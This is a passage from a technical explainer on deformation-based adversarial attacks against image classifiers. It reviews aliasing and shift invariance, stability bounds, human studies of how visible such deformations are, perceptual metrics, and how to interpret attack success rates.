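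The formula doesn't imply that larger pictures are easier to attack. If a photograph is doubled in width and height, and the network responds to it as before, it has four times as many edge pixels, but each has a quarter of the weight and half the slope. The displacement therefore doubles in pixels but stays the same as a fraction of the picture's width.

The formula is exact for a linear classifier and a picture with constant slopes, but for a real network it is only an approximation, the same one ADef makes at each step.

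Edges dominate in real deforming fields too. Xiao and colleagues plotted the deforming fields that stAdv found and saw the longest arrows near the edges of objects, sometimes pointing different ways along the same edge. When they made a classifier label a photograph of a mountain bike as a "goldfish", a "Maltese dog" and a "tabby cat", nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike, although there were other objects in the scene. They link the role of edges to the way networks extract edges in their early layers. But the arrows would gather at edges with any classifier, since movement in a flat area has no effect. The concentration of movement on the bike is better evidence about the network, because the other objects have edges too.

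### Convolution and the skipped positions

All of this assumes that the weights don't cancel each other out when the picture moves. Convolutional networks were supposed to make them cancel. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, over its input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. If the picture shifts by one pixel, the layer's output, known as a feature map, shifts by one pixel as well. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, distinguishes this property, shift-equivariance, from shift-invariance, where the output doesn't change at all:

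$$\text{equivariance: } F(\text{Shift}(x)) = \text{Shift}(F(x)), \qquad \text{invariance: } F(\text{Shift}(x)) = F(x).$$

A network can turn equivariance into invariance by summing its last feature map over all positions, because shifting the map doesn't change the sum. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) proves that a network built this way gives the same answer wherever a pattern appears, even for patterns unlike any in its training data. The proof requires that no layer skips positions.

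To save computation, some layers in most networks keep only every second value in each direction, which is called subsampling. Zhang illustrates the effect with max-pooling, a common layer that takes the largest value in each small window. If the row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, keeping the larger value of each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one position, with the value that drops off one end returning at the other, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The sum doubles from 2 to 4 although the pattern is the same.

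This is called aliasing. By the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal fully only if there are at least two for every cycle of its finest oscillation. With fewer samples, fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern, as when the wheels of a car in a film seem to spin backwards.

Azulay and Weiss show when subsampling is harmless. They call a feature map $r$ "shiftable" if the values at the skipped positions can be recovered from the values at the kept positions $x_i$ by a fixed interpolation rule $B$:

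$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i).$$

Summing both sides over all positions $x$ gives $\sum_x r(x) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$, where $K$ is a constant. The left-hand side doesn't change when the picture shifts, so the sum over the kept positions doesn't change either. The same holds for some deformations that move parts of the picture by different amounts, as long as each feature and the area of the image it responds to stay inside a part that moves as one piece.

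If the maps aren't shiftable, exact invariance holds only for shifts by whole multiples of the total subsampling factor. This factor is 60 for InceptionResNetV2, an ImageNet classifier, so the guarantee covers one shift in 3,600.

### Shifts of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss moved or rescaled each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by a single pixel and checked whether the network's top label changed. The rate depended strongly on how they presented the pictures. When they cropped a square from the photograph and moved the crop by one pixel, the label changed for 5% to 14% of pictures in VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. When they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels and placed it on a black background, the label changed for 11% to 29%. They treated every picture the same way, without searching for a harmful shift. The counts include changes from one wrong label to another, so these figures aren't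 attack success rates.

Azulay and Weiss found that training on random crops, as all of these networks had, taught them to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble the training data. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet face the camera in the middle of a close-up. A one-pixel shift hardly ever changed the label of a test picture much like the training pictures, but it changed the labels of the least typical ones up to about 30% of the time.

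When Azulay and Weiss trained a simple classifier on a network's early layers, a one-pixel shift changed its answer less than 5% of the time. The rate rose for classifiers trained on later layers, where more subsampling had accumulated.

### Repairing the aliasing

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. Zhang built this into max-pooling by taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result, and then discarding positions. In the example above, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, both of which sum to 3.

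On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained without shifted pictures gave the same label to two random shifts of a picture 88.1% of the time. With the widest blur, this consistency rose to 98.1% and accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0%. On ImageNet, ResNet50's consistency rose by at most 2.1 percentage points. Zhang left robustness to adversarial examples to future research.

Azulay and Weiss tested these anti-aliased networks and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the label for about 15% of the shrunken pictures. They attribute this to the non-linear steps between layers, which can bring back the fine detail that the blur removed. For example, blurring a single bright dot with the filter 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value leaves either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on where the dot stood. Both add up to 8, but if the next unit activates only for values above 5, it will activate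 only in the second case. This proves that blurring can't guarantee invariance, but Azulay and Weiss did not measure whether this effect accounts for the 15%.

Networks can be made exactly invariant to shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly invariant with an accuracy of about 80%, similar to that of a comparable network with subsampling. However, this approach would require too much computation for large pictures. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) avoids that computation by using the content of the feature map to choose which positions to keep, so that the choice moves with the picture. This gives exact invariance without any blur, but the tests used circular shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side come back on the other, whereas a real camera movement brings new scenery into view.

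Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications, cut the picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and process each patch as a unit. These patches also form a coarse grid, and a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. So this design doesn't guarantee invariance either, although that alone doesn't determine how often a shift would change the label in practice.

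### Invariance to shifts is not enough

Even a perfectly shift-invariant network could be open to deformation attacks. In the notation of the ADef formula, a uniform shift by a small vector $v$ changes the score by $\sum_p \alpha(p)\cdot v$. Invariance makes this zero for every $v$, so the vectors $\alpha(p)$ must add up to zero, but individual vectors can still be nonzero. The space of deforming fields for a 299 by 299 picture has 178,802 dimensions, and shift-invariance makes the score insensitive in only two of them.

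Some of the remaining sensitivity is necessary. A 4 differs from a 9 mainly in the gap at the top. Shifting the whole digit doesn't change the gap, but moving the two strokes towards each other closes it. A classifier that ignored every movement of the strokes towards each other couldn't tell the two digits apart.

Aliasing isn't necessary for the attack either. One of the two MNIST networks that Alaifari and colleagues attacked has no pooling or other subsampling layer, and ADef fooled it on more than 99% of images, a rate similar to that for the network with max-pooling. The network without pooling still isn't shift-invariant, because its last layers give each position its own weights. This result doesn't show how much aliasing helps an attacker against large networks. The shift experiments don't show it either, because they didn't use an attack that chooses its own deformation.

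### What pooling contributes

For decades, the textbook reason for using pooling layers was that they make a network tolerate small deformations. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*. They deformed ImageNet pictures by randomly moving the points of a 5 by 5 grid up to 10 pixels in each direction and interpolating smoothly between them. Then they measured how much the deformation changed each layer's output, relative to the distance between that layer's outputs for two unrelated pictures.

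Before training, networks with max-pooling were less sensitive to deformation than networks without it, but this difference nearly disappeared after training. The networks with pooling became more sensitive during training, which suggests that pooling had given them more stability than the task required. Experiments on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of subsampling showed the same pattern.

The smoothness of the filters did matter. A smooth filter, whose neighbouring weights are similar, works much like a blur followed by a coarser filter. Ruderman and colleagues built networks with random filters smoothed to different degrees and found that smoother filters made the networks more stable. They also trained networks on artificial tasks in which each class consisted of deformed copies of one MNIST digit. Networks trained on stronger deformations learned smoother filters.

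So the training task largely determines how stable a network is to deformations. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on ordinary pictures and includes no deformations chosen to cause errors. Ruderman and colleagues measured only average sensitivity to deformation and named the worst case as a question for future work.

### Proofs of stability

Some mathematical guarantees hold for every deformation, including the worst. At the start of *Group Invariant Scattering*, Mallat (2011) warns that a representation can be unaffected by shifts yet extremely sensitive to deformation. For example, the modulus of the Fourier transform records the strength of each spatial frequency in a picture, but not where the waves begin, so it is the same for every shifted copy. But shrinking or stretching the picture by 1% moves a fine ripple from a frequency of 100 to 101 or 99, which may be a completely different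 entry in the representation. This change in frequency grows in proportion to the frequency itself, so no single constant bounds it.

Mallat's alternative, the scattering transform, has the structure of a convolutional network. It filters the picture with wavelets, which are short localised waves, removes the signs of the results, repeats this several times, and averages. If $\Phi$ is such a description, $x$ the picture and $x^{\tau}$ its deformed version, the stability that Mallat requires of it is

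$$\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x^{\tau})\| \le C\,\|x\|\,\big(\sup|\nabla\tau| + \sup|H\tau|\big).$$

$\nabla\tau$ measures how much neighbouring arrows differ, and $H\tau$ measures how quickly that difference varies. The length of the arrows doesn't appear, so a uniform shift adds nothing to the expression.

By this measure, ADef's deformations aren't necessarily small. Enlarging a 299 by 299 photograph by 1% moves the corners by about 2 pixels, but neighbouring arrows differ by only 0.01 pixels. In the unsmoothed field of the worked example, no arrow is longer than 0.133 pixels, but neighbouring arrows differ by up to 0.27. Under the theorem, the description can therefore change much more for ADef's field than for the enlargement, so an attack that succeeds with short arrows that differ sharply from their neighbours doesn't contradict the theorem.

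The scattering transform uses fixed filters, whereas an ordinary network learns its filters from data. Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, bring the theory closer to ordinary networks. Their bound has one term for local distortion and one for the length of the arrows:

$$\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x^{\tau})\| \le \big(C_1\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty + C_2\|\tau\|_\infty\big)\,\|x\|.$$

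The constant $C_2$ shrinks as the last layer becomes coarser. $C_1$ grows with the size of the patches that each layer processes. For images, it grows as the cube of the patch width, so 5 by 5 patches give a constant about 4.6 times as large as 3 by 3 patches. This favours many layers with small filters.

A classifier can be unstable even when its description of the image is stable, because it may magnify small differences in that description. Bietti and Mairal bound the change in a prediction by the change in the description times a norm of the classifier, which is useful only if training keeps that norm small. For ordinary networks with rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero, the corresponding factor is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any input. If each of 20 layers can stretch an input by 1.5, the product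 is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Nothing in ordinary training keeps this product low. A bound this loose allows large changes in the prediction but doesn't prove that they occur.

### Typical and worst-case deformations

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, asked how networks respond to a typical smooth deformation. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that can be smoothly undone, so it neither tears nor folds the picture.) They drew random ones with an average displacement of about one pixel and compared their effect on the network's output $f$ with that of random noise $\eta$ of the same size in pixel values:

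$$R_f = \frac{\operatorname{median}\,\|f(x^{\tau}) - f(x)\|^2}{\operatorname{median}\,\|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|^2}.$$

In untrained networks, $R_f$ was about 1. After training, it was mostly between 0.01 and 0.1 in strong architectures, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a dataset of clothing pictures. Because $R_f$ compares squared distances, a smooth deformation moved the output of these networks only about a tenth to a third as far as noise did. Simple networks didn't learn this relative stability. A fully connected network, which has no convolutions, ended training with $R_f$ above 1.

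Trained networks are thus fairly good at ignoring the typical smooth deformation, yet ADef fools them almost every time. This is possible because the median describes deformations drawn at random, while the attacker chooses one deliberately. In the table above, 10,000 edge pixels give the attacker a 100-fold advantage. The random fields of Petrini and colleagues are smooth, so their arrows aren't independent and the factor of $\sqrt{n}$ doesn't strictly apply, but a random field is still unlikely to line up with the classifier's weights.

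Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the test error was close to $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, and the logarithms of the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97. But $R_f$ is a ratio that can fall because the network has become more sensitive to noise, so more accurate networks are not necessarily harder to attack with deformations. Petrini and colleagues found that larger training sets always made the networks more sensitive to noise, while sensitivity to deformations rose in some cases and fell in others.

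In their interpretation, an accurate classifier's score must change steeply near its decision boundaries to separate similar pictures with different labels. In the formula for $d$, a steeper score means a larger $w$ and a shorter displacement, unless the gap $|f|$ grows along with it. They demonstrated this mechanism in a simplified model with two classes in parallel stripes. For real networks it remains a conjecture, and they left others to test whether networks that withstand deformation attacks also have a low $R_f$.

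## How visible are the deformations?

Alaifari and colleagues describe ADef's deformations as "almost imperceptible". They didn't test this on human observers, so the only support for this description is their own judgement, the examples they printed and two measurements (the displacement size and the largest change to any pixel value).

### Distance and colour

| Network | Image width | Average displacement size | Share of image width | Average ℓ∞ change |
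|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with max-pooling | 28 pixels | 1.20 pixels | 4.3% | 0.75 |
| MNIST, without pooling | 28 pixels | 1.08 pixels | 3.9% | 0.77 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 299 pixels | 0.60 pixels | 0.20% | 0.20 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 224 pixels | 0.56 pixels | 0.25% | 0.19 |

The averages cover only the images on which the attack succeeded.

A deformation that moves parts of the image by about one pixel can change some pixel values by 0.75. Pixel noise of that size could erase the digit, but a deformation makes such large changes only at the edges of strokes. A viewer sees a stroke of the same colour and nearly the same shape in a slightly different place. Alaifari and colleagues illustrate this with a digit that they shifted by a couple of pixels, turned by 10° or bent smoothly. All three versions are far from the original in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

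The MNIST displacements are less subtle than their sizes in pixels suggest, because each digit image is only 28 pixels wide. A movement of 4.3% of the width would be about 13 pixels in a 299-pixel-wide photograph. The budget of 3 pixels allows a movement of 11% of the digit image's width, but only 1% of the photograph's.

Xiao and colleagues argue that people barely notice smooth deformations of digits because handwriting already varies in this way. A bent 4 looks like a 4 written by someone else. This is a good reason to expect deformed digits to look natural, but a person might still be able to tell one from its original.

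### Short arrows and smooth fields

When Alaifari and colleagues smoothed ADef's fields more strongly on Inception-v3, the displacements grew and the attack succeeded less often within the limit of 3 pixels:

| Standard deviation of the filter | Success rate | Average displacement size | Average ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 pixels | 0.16 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 0.20 |
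| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 pixels | 0.26 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 pixels | 0.31 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 pixels | 0.37 |

The table's averages exclude failed attacks, so they understate how much further the smoother fields move pixels. If each failure counted as 3 pixels, the average would be 0.55 pixels without smoothing and 1.76 pixels with the widest filter.

A longer displacement isn't always easier to see. If neighbouring pixels along a straight vertical edge in a photograph move alternately half a pixel left and half a pixel right, the edge becomes ragged. If the whole edge and its surroundings move 3 pixels left, the edge stays straight. The second displacement is six times as long, but it may well be harder to notice.

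When Alaifari and colleagues used the widest filter on a photograph of a recreational vehicle, the deformation exceeded 3 pixels and therefore counted as a failure. They suggest that this limit may be "rather conservative" for smooth fields in large images. If so, the success rate of 67.54% underestimates how often a smooth, inconspicuous deformation can fool the network. However, they didn't measure when such deformations become visible, and a limit on displacement size alone couldn't mark that point, because displacement size is not a distance between images.

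### Which picture looks more real?

Xiao and colleagues tested their stAdv deformations on people. They attacked 600 photographs from a dataset compatible with ImageNet and recruited 93 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In each trial, a participant saw an original and its deformed version side by side for 2 seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the one that looked more realistic. Each participant could do at most 50 trials, and each pair received about five judgements. Across 2,740 judgements, participants chose the deformed picture 47.01% ± 1.96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the deformed pictures looked as realistic as the originals.

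The paper doesn't define the ±1.96, but it is close to the 95% margin for 2,740 independent judgements, which would be ±1.87. If it is a 95% margin, the score is slightly but reliably below 50%, so participants could sometimes tell which picture was deformed. If they recognised it in a share $d$ of the trials and guessed in the rest, they would choose the deformed picture in $(1-d)/2$ of all trials, and a score of 47.01% gives a $d$ of about 6%.

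This is good evidence that the deformed photographs look natural. In most real attacks the viewer never sees the original, so a natural look is enough to avoid suspicion. The result is weaker evidence that the deformations are imperceptible, because participants had to say which picture was more realistic, not whether the two differed. Someone who noticed that a wheel was further to the left in one picture would still have had to guess which position was real. Participants would probably also score close to 50% if the altered photograph were just the original shifted by ten pixels.

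The average also doesn't show how visibility varied between images. About 36 of the 600 deformations could have been obvious and the rest invisible, or all of them could have been faintly visible. Five judgements per pair are too few to tell which. Participants also saw no pictures with pixel noise, so the study doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's conclusion that stAdv's examples are harder to spot than those of other attacks.

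The result applies to ADef only loosely, because stAdv's penalty directly discourages ragged edges, while ADef relies on a mild filter.

### Same or different?

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, asked participants whether two pictures were the same. Participants saw a photograph and its attacked version one after the other, in random order, for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen in between. They gave about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, which were made using seven attacks with three budgets each. They also saw additional pairs of identical pictures and called 4.1% of those "different".

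| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Pixel noise in the ℓ∞ norm (2/255, 4/255, 8/255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Pixel noise in the ℓ2 norm | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |

The percentages are the shares of pairs that participants called "different". With the small budget, participants noticed stAdv's deformations only slightly more often than they called identical pictures different, but with the large budget they noticed more than a third of the deformations. How visible a deformation is therefore depends heavily on the budget, as it does for pixel noise. The table doesn't show whether deformations or pixel noise are harder to see in general, because Laidlaw and colleagues gave the same name to budgets with roughly similar visibility.

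The figures probably overstate how visible a deformation has to be to fool an undefended network. Laidlaw and colleagues made them by attacking networks they had already trained against the same attack. Such networks are harder to fool, so the attack is more likely to need the largest deformation allowed.

### When the digit itself changes

A displacement of half a pixel is very unlikely to change what a photograph shows, but a small movement can matter in a handwritten digit. Alaifari and colleagues observe that some deformed digits took on features of the target class. In one example, the top of a 4 curved slightly towards the shape of a 9. When they deformed a single 9 so that the classifier labelled it as each of the other digits, the easiest target was 4, which people also find similar to a 9. It took a displacement size of 0.57 pixels, compared with 2.37 for 0 and 2.53 for 1.

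The budget allows a deformation that makes a 4 look like a 9 to people too. Each pixel can move 3 pixels, so two strokes can move 6 pixels closer together, more than a fifth of the picture's width. That could close the gap at the top of a narrow 4. ADef normally stops well short of this because it ends as soon as the classifier's label changes. But Alaifari and colleagues didn't ask people to label the deformed digits, so it is unknown what share of the successful attacks left the "true" label in doubt.

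A test of this kind exists for pixel changes. For *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter recruited 399 participants and had each one label 25 pictures, with ten labels to choose from. Separate groups saw the originals, adversarial examples meant to fool only a network, and pictures that the researchers had altered to mislead people too. The table gives the participants' average accuracy:

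| Dataset and size of the change | Originals | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nearly 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The perturbation budget for the bottom-right cell was more than three times the 8/255 common for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, a team member redrew the digits by hand in a photo editor, changing an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784. Hardly anyone then gave the original label.

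A perturbation set can therefore contain pictures that show something else, but an attack won't necessarily find them. The digits altered to fool only the network differed from the originals in about as many pixels as the redrawn ones, yet people read them as easily as the originals. Sharif and colleagues caution against concluding that earlier adversarial examples were perceptible. People might or might not misread deformed digits, and the curved 4 is a reason to run the same test on them.

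Anyone can see that a photograph has been rotated by 30°, the limit in Engstrom and colleagues' rotation-translation attack, but an aeroplane in it is still an aeroplane. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish a "perceptual" threat model, which contains only changes that people can't see, from an "unrestricted" one, which contains any input that people and the classifier label differently. A rotated aeroplane that a network calls a ship belongs in the unrestricted model. The error is real, and anyone could cause it by accidentally holding a camera at an angle, but it isn't evidence that imperceptible deformations fool networks.

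### Formulas that stand in for people

Researchers usually treat a pixel norm as a proxy for human judgement, often without checking that the two agree. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveys 32 papers and finds that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

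The $\ell_2$ distance can be a poor measure of how visibly a deformation changes a picture. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 photographs, of a dog and a horse, that Engstrom and colleagues had slightly rotated and shifted. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture had changed, and the $\ell_2$ distance from the original was at least 15.83, although the pictures still looked similar. When the researchers altered pictures to mislead people, a distance of 6 was enough for participants to mislabel 43% of them. So any $\ell_2$ limit high enough to allow the harmless rotations would also allow the misleading pictures.

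The behavioural experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* extends this to every pixel norm, from $p = 0$ to $p = \infty$, and none fits human perception. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also reject the norms. They built a public database of human ratings of adversarial images and used it to evaluate fifteen possible replacements.

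An older replacement is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers use to assess image quality. Its highest value, 1, means two images are identical. SSIM handles deformations badly. Sharif and colleagues report an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its rotated and shifted version, but 0.95 between a portrait of the actress Judi Dench and the same portrait with the actor Daniel Craig's face.

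Newer measures use a neural network. The best known is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. To compare two images, the user passes both through a trained classifier, records the outputs of several internal layers, normalises them, and joins them into one long list $\phi(x)$. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the distance is

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

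These layers respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, so moving an edge slightly should change their output less than it changes the raw pixels.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with the answers in their same-or-different experiment. When LPIPS used AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, an attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called "different". Even with an untrained network, LPIPS did better than the $\ell_2$ norm. LPIPS also gave similar distances to noise, deformations and recolouring that were about equally visible, which no pixel norm did. For this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues built a defence on LPIPS.

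A correlation between averages doesn't show that LPIPS is reliable for individual images, however, because its errors could cancel within each attack. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tests a deep network's internal representation, among other measures, and concludes that it doesn't match human perception either. The two findings are compatible if such measures rank attacks better than they rank images. Bezirganyan (2023) doubts that LPIPS can even rank attacks. In *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, he found it unsuitable for comparing pixel-noise attacks with Wasserstein attacks, which limit how much brightness may move and how far.

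This uncertainty affects any claim that one attack is stronger than another at equal visibility. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, combined several styles of attack and found that the combinations caused far more errors than the individual attacks at the same perceptual distortion. They measured distortion with LPIPS and SSIM, so the comparison depends on how well those measures match human perception.

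LPIPS is a neural network, so it can be attacked too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that changes too small for people to see can alter which images such a metric rates as similar. The experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues hints at the same weakness. Two of their seven attacks search for the image that most misleads the classifier within a fixed LPIPS distance. At a distance of 0.5, participants called 9% of one attack's pairs "different" and 27% of the other's. Part of that gap may be because one attack used less of the allowed distance, but the limit on LPIPS did not guarantee equal visibility.

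## What does a success rate near 99% show?

The figure of 99% summarises four measurements, one for each undefended network that Alaifari and colleagues attacked. Two of the networks were small MNIST networks, MNIST-A with max-pooling and MNIST-B without, and the other two were pretrained ImageNet classifiers. An attack counted as successful if it changed a correct label to any wrong one with a displacement size of at most 3 pixels.

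| Network | Clean accuracy | ADef's success rate | Robust accuracy | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 98.99% | 99.85% | 0.15% | 7.0 |
| MNIST-B | 98.91% | 99.51% | 0.48% | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.56% | 98.94% | 0.82% | 4.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.97% | 99.78% | 0.17% | 4.2 |

The robust accuracy can be calculated from the two columns before it. Of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, Inception-v3 labelled about 38,800 correctly, and ADef failed on about 410 of those. Most of the deformations were well below the 3-pixel limit, but their sizes varied a lot. Two printed examples for Inception-v3 have displacement sizes of 0.061 and 2.791 pixels.

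stAdv did equally well on other undefended networks. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% on three MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10 the rate was 99.56% for a network with 0.47 million parameters and 98.84% for one with 46 million, so a hundredfold increase in size made almost no difference. They give no success rate for ImageNet. Alaifari and colleagues were the first to report one for a deformation attack.

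The much simpler rotation-translation attack also caused a great many errors. Engstrom and colleagues report the accuracy that remains over all test images:

| Dataset | Clean | One random draw | Worst of 10 draws | By gradient | On the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

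The grid's 775 combinations include the unaltered picture, so the conversion to success rates is exact. The success rates are 73.8% on MNIST, 97.0% on CIFAR-10 and 58.6% on ImageNet.

A rotation or shift can push part of a picture out of the frame, but this lost content can't be the main cause of the networks' failures. Engstrom and colleagues trained and attacked networks on pictures with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view, and the grid search still cut accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

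### Successful and failed attacks

Anyone with the network can verify a successful attack by giving the network the deformed picture and checking that the label is wrong. A failed attack shows only that one search, from one starting point and with a limited number of steps, didn't find a deformation that changes the label.

The CIFAR-10 row of the table shows that an attack's failure can be misleading evidence of robustness. The gradient search had full access to the network but left its accuracy at 62.7%. Ten random guesses lowered it to 20.1%, and the grid search lowered it to 2.8%. All three searches attacked the same network within the same limits, so a researcher who had run only the gradient search would have overestimated the robust accuracy more than twentyfold.

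Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift to find out why. They saw many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck, and on MNIST large flat regions, where the gradient gives it no direction to follow. The angles that fool a network also don't form one continuous range. With pixel noise, by contrast, PGD reached nearly the same loss from every starting point that Mądry and colleagues tried.

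Random guessing can also miss harmful combinations of rotation and shift when they are rare. If 20% of the allowed combinations fool the network on an image, ten random draws will find at least one of them 89% of the time, but if only 1% do, the chance falls to about 10%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images have only a small number of harmful combinations.

An attack can also fail because the attacker has ignored part of the system. Xiao and colleagues tested a defence that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it before the picture reaches the network. This restored the correct label for 45% to 50% of stAdv's CIFAR-10 examples and 59% to 80% of its MNIST examples. They then treated the filter as the first layer of the network and attacked the combined system, and the success rate returned to nearly 100%.

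ADef's rates are therefore good evidence of weakness, and the remaining 1% of images is hardly evidence of strength.

### What the rate depends on

The limit on displacement size matters most when interpreting the success rate. For MNIST-A, the displacement sizes of the successful deformations averaged 1.195 pixels, with a maximum of 3. If a share $p$ of them exceeded 1 pixel, the average could be at most $1 + 2p$, so $p$ must be at least 9.8%. With a limit of 1 pixel, the same deformations would give a success rate of no more than about 90%, and possibly much less.

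With a large budget, the success rate is also a poor way to compare networks. It is almost the same for MNIST-A (99.85%) and ResNet-101 (99.78%), although the attack on MNIST-A needed far larger displacements relative to the picture's width. Alaifari and colleagues use the displacements rather than the success rates to conclude that ImageNet classifiers are much more vulnerable than MNIST classifiers.

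In principle, an attacker with more access to the network can do at least as well as one with less, because they can ignore the extra access. In practice, an attack that uses gradients badly can do worse than ten blind guesses, so the label "white-box" alone is weak evidence that a test was thorough.

The choice of images affects the success rate too. The ImageNet network misclassified 68.6% of all pictures after the grid search, but it had misclassified 24.0% before the attack. Counting every error would give a rate ten percentage points above the 58.6% that the attack achieved on correctly labelled pictures. A researcher could also lower the rate by testing only typical, easily recognised pictures, which tend to be further from a decision boundary.

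The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. ADef's MNIST rates are for reaching any wrong digit, while stAdv has to reach a particular label, which is harder. For example, if small deformations can turn a certain 4 into only three of the nine wrong digits, an untargeted attack on it succeeds, but an attack with a randomly chosen target succeeds one time in three.

Even undefended networks differ in their training. The standard recipes for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet include random crops, which are a mild form of training on shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues left out the crops, ImageNet accuracy under the grid search fell from 31.4% to 16.5%.

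All this makes it risky to compare rates across papers. ADef's 98.94% on Inception-v3 and stAdv's 98.84% on the larger CIFAR-10 network come from different tests. ADef could move pixels by at most 3 pixels and cause any wrong label, while stAdv had to produce a prescribed label and had no limit on distance, only a penalty on uneven movement. The datasets and networks also differed. Similarly, the grid search's 58.6% on ImageNet doesn't show that rotation is a weaker attack than ADef, because neither perturbation set contains the other and the two papers used different networks. A fair comparison needs the same network, images, perturbation set and goal, as in the table of rotation-translation searches.

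### Newer undefended networks

The networks in these experiments are now old. Spatial tests of vision transformers and other newer models from 2025 and 2026 use movements that are simpler than ADef's or designed differently, and their results are less extreme.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested XCiT, a family of vision transformers that also contain convolutional layers, on the worst shift of each picture. They tried all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, with pixels that left on one side returning on the other. ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the small version and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller "nano" version, so the attack succeeded on 13.5% and 27.7% of the pictures each had classified correctly. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps lowered accuracy nearly as much, to 71.3% and 52.9%.

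They then rebuilt XCiT to remove aliasing and other features that depend on position. Under the worst whole-pixel shift, the rebuilt networks kept accuracies of 81.3% and 69.9%, close to their clean accuracies. This is better evidence than the earlier experiments gave that such design choices cause most of the weakness to shifts, although it covers only shifts. Training also took much longer, at 487 hours instead of 69 for the small version.

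How the designs compare also depends on the kind of shift. A plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than the other designs tested when the shift brought new scenery into view, as when a camera moves. It did better than the designs that mix transformers with convolution when the image shifted by a fraction of a pixel.

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question, and answer in words. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave one of these models, Qwen3-VL-2B, multiple-choice questions about pictures and then moved the pictures slightly. A single shift changed the answer 6.2% of the time, but for 16.8% of the pictures, at least one of the shifts they tried changed it. For rotations, the figures were 12.2% and 16.6%. A single rotation was about twice as likely as a single shift to change the answer, but rotations changed the answer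 for about the same share of pictures, presumably because fewer were tried on each one.

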